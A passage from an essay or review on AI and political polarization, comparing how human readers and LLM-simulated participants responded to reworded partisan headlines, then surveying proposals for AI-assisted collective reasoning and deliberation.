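Feroz and Kunst also gave the same tasks to simulated participants, which were LLMs answering as people with the same demographic profiles as the human volunteers. They used six OpenAI models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.

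| | Human participants | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Milder words | No effect | Clear improvement with all six models |
| New framing, conservatives | Improvement | Generally the same direction, but too large on some measures |
| New framing, liberals | No backfire | Backfire with three of the six models |
| Strong partisans | No more responsive than others | More responsive with all six models |

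A newsroom that tested its rewrites only on simulated readers would have approved the useless version in the first experiment, and might have rejected the successful one for fear of upsetting liberals. The models were also wrong about strong partisans, the readers a newsroom would most want to reach with such a project. Newer models may predict people better, but a newsroom would still need to check their predictions against human readers.

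Even the successful rewriting falls short of agreement on facts, because trusting an opinion headline more isn't the same as holding more accurate beliefs. The same technique could presumably make a misleading headline more acceptable. The experiments covered only liberal headlines, so they don't show whether rewriting Fox News headlines would make liberals trust them more. Feroz and Kunst also cite a study in which LLMs that edited news for bias often introduced factual errors or changed the meaning.

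Publishers may object as well. Roper reports that when Google began testing a feature that rewrites their headlines, one media executive said, "They're intervening in our journalism."

### AI for collective reasoning

Other proposals use AI to help groups of citizens reason together. The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?* introduces a 2025 panel that included Saffron Huang, co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, and refers to "very promising results" in Taiwan and elsewhere in building consensus on polarizing issues. Consensus on what to do may be easier to reach than agreement on what is true, because people can accept the same compromise on a law while disagreeing about the facts behind it.

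Andrew Hall is similarly ambitious in Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, where he sees AI as a chance to rebuild self-government. He compares it to the printing press, which the philosopher Condorcet credited with opening "so many doors to truth". Matthews uses the press as his classic example of a technology that drove people apart, because it spread Protestant ideas and made contradictions between texts easier to see. The two accounts are compatible, since easier access to information can improve knowledge and deepen conflict at the same time.

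*AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, is more sceptical. It says that much of the research on AI and democracy assumes the remedy is better deliberation, often in "mini-publics", small groups of citizens chosen by lot. Advocates expect these groups to avoid the polarization of ordinary politics. The essay argues that researchers should instead study lasting publics and how AI might change them and the feedback they depend on.

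The same criticism applies to the experiments on AI fact-checking, which mostly recruit strangers for a survey, correct them individually and end there. A person's party, church or union has far longer to influence what she believes. A study that followed whole groups could show whether a correction that one member accepts from a chatbot spreads to the others, or whether she abandons it once she is back among people who disagree.
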